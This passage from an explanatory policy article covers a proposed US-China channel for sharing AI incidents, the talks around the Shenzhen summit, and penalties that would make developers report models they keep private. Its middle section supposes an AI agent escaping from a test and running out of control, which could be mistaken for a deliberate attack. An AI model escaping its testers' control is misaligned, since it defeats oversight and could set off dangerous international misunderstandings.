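Both governments must also learn of incidents before they can share them. Triolo says each would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious ones. A Chinese state-media account makes a similar point in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, asking which incidents countries must report, how quickly, what they should share and what happens if they don't. It also suggests that California could go first, which matters because the US federal government has no comparable reporting law.

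A message through the channel would have to persuade the other side that an attack was an accident. That may be impossible if a government could also use that excuse to cover a deliberate attack. Technical details, such as records showing that the agent had escaped from a test, would make the claim more believable, but they could reveal how the company tests its models. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

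The leader would probably send more of these warnings than its rival, because its companies run the most capable agents first, so it would have to admit more failures than it heard about. This is a modest disadvantage of leading, and worth accepting if the warnings stop China from mistaking a runaway agent for an American attack. Leading may also have made the agreement easier to reach. Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve such talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

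Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in mid-November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, but neither government has explained how anyone would check this (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Before the summit, he had said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods would be more useful to companies than the military agreement, because it could spread good safety tests without revealing how to build a stronger model.

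It is unclear whether the promised dialogue took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the two governments had set it for 27 November, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Three days before that date, Abiri, the critic of deregulation, was still proposing topics for it in 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). He wanted the countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An Associated Press report of 1 December, published by WPXI as *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, covers the Shenzhen summit but doesn't mention the dialogue. The leaders discussed AI in November, but that doesn't show that the officials met separately or that the incident channel is working.

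### Do government orders teach companies to hide their models?

After the June export-control order, Axios suggested that the best American developers might become wary of showing off their most capable models, for fear of more government intervention. The order followed a report by outside researchers on a model that Anthropic had released for general use, so a company could conclude that it should keep its next model private or make outside testing harder.

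The leading companies haven't obviously drawn that conclusion. Anthropic, the target of the order, promised the government earlier access to its models and kept releasing new ones. OpenAI told the public that Astra might be Critical before the company was certain. But a well-hidden model leaves no public trace, so public releases are weak evidence about what companies keep back.

Mandatory confidential reporting is meant to solve this problem. If developers must tell the government about their strongest models, including those they don't sell, officials will know about a model even when customers can't use it. Confidentiality also removes one legitimate reason not to report, the fear of informing competitors. California's rules on internal models are a start, but they require companies to summarize only the assessments they choose to make. A developer that expects a bad result can therefore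 skip the test, unless government testers are allowed to run it themselves.

The penalty also has to be large enough to make hiding a model more expensive than reporting it. Suppose a company thinks that showing officials a new model carries a 10 percent chance of an order that would cost it $500 million. Reporting then has an expected cost of $50 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation wouldn't change the company's decision even if it were certain to be caught. If half of all hidden models were discovered and the only consequence was a fine, the fine would have to exceed $100 million. A European fine could be that large, since it can reach 3 percent of sales, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales.

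A government can also make reporting less risky. If clear rules lowered the chance of a damaging order to 1 percent, a $10 million fine would be enough in the same example. Ferren wants officials and companies to decide together, openly and consistently, when to restrict a model. In aviation, American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

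The reply to Axios's charge is therefore sound only if the reporting law carries serious penalties and companies that obey it are treated predictably. Even then, the law would inform officials, not the people who have to repair the software. Glasswing's partners could fix the flaws in their software because Anthropic gave them the model, and a confidential report to the government would not have given them that access.
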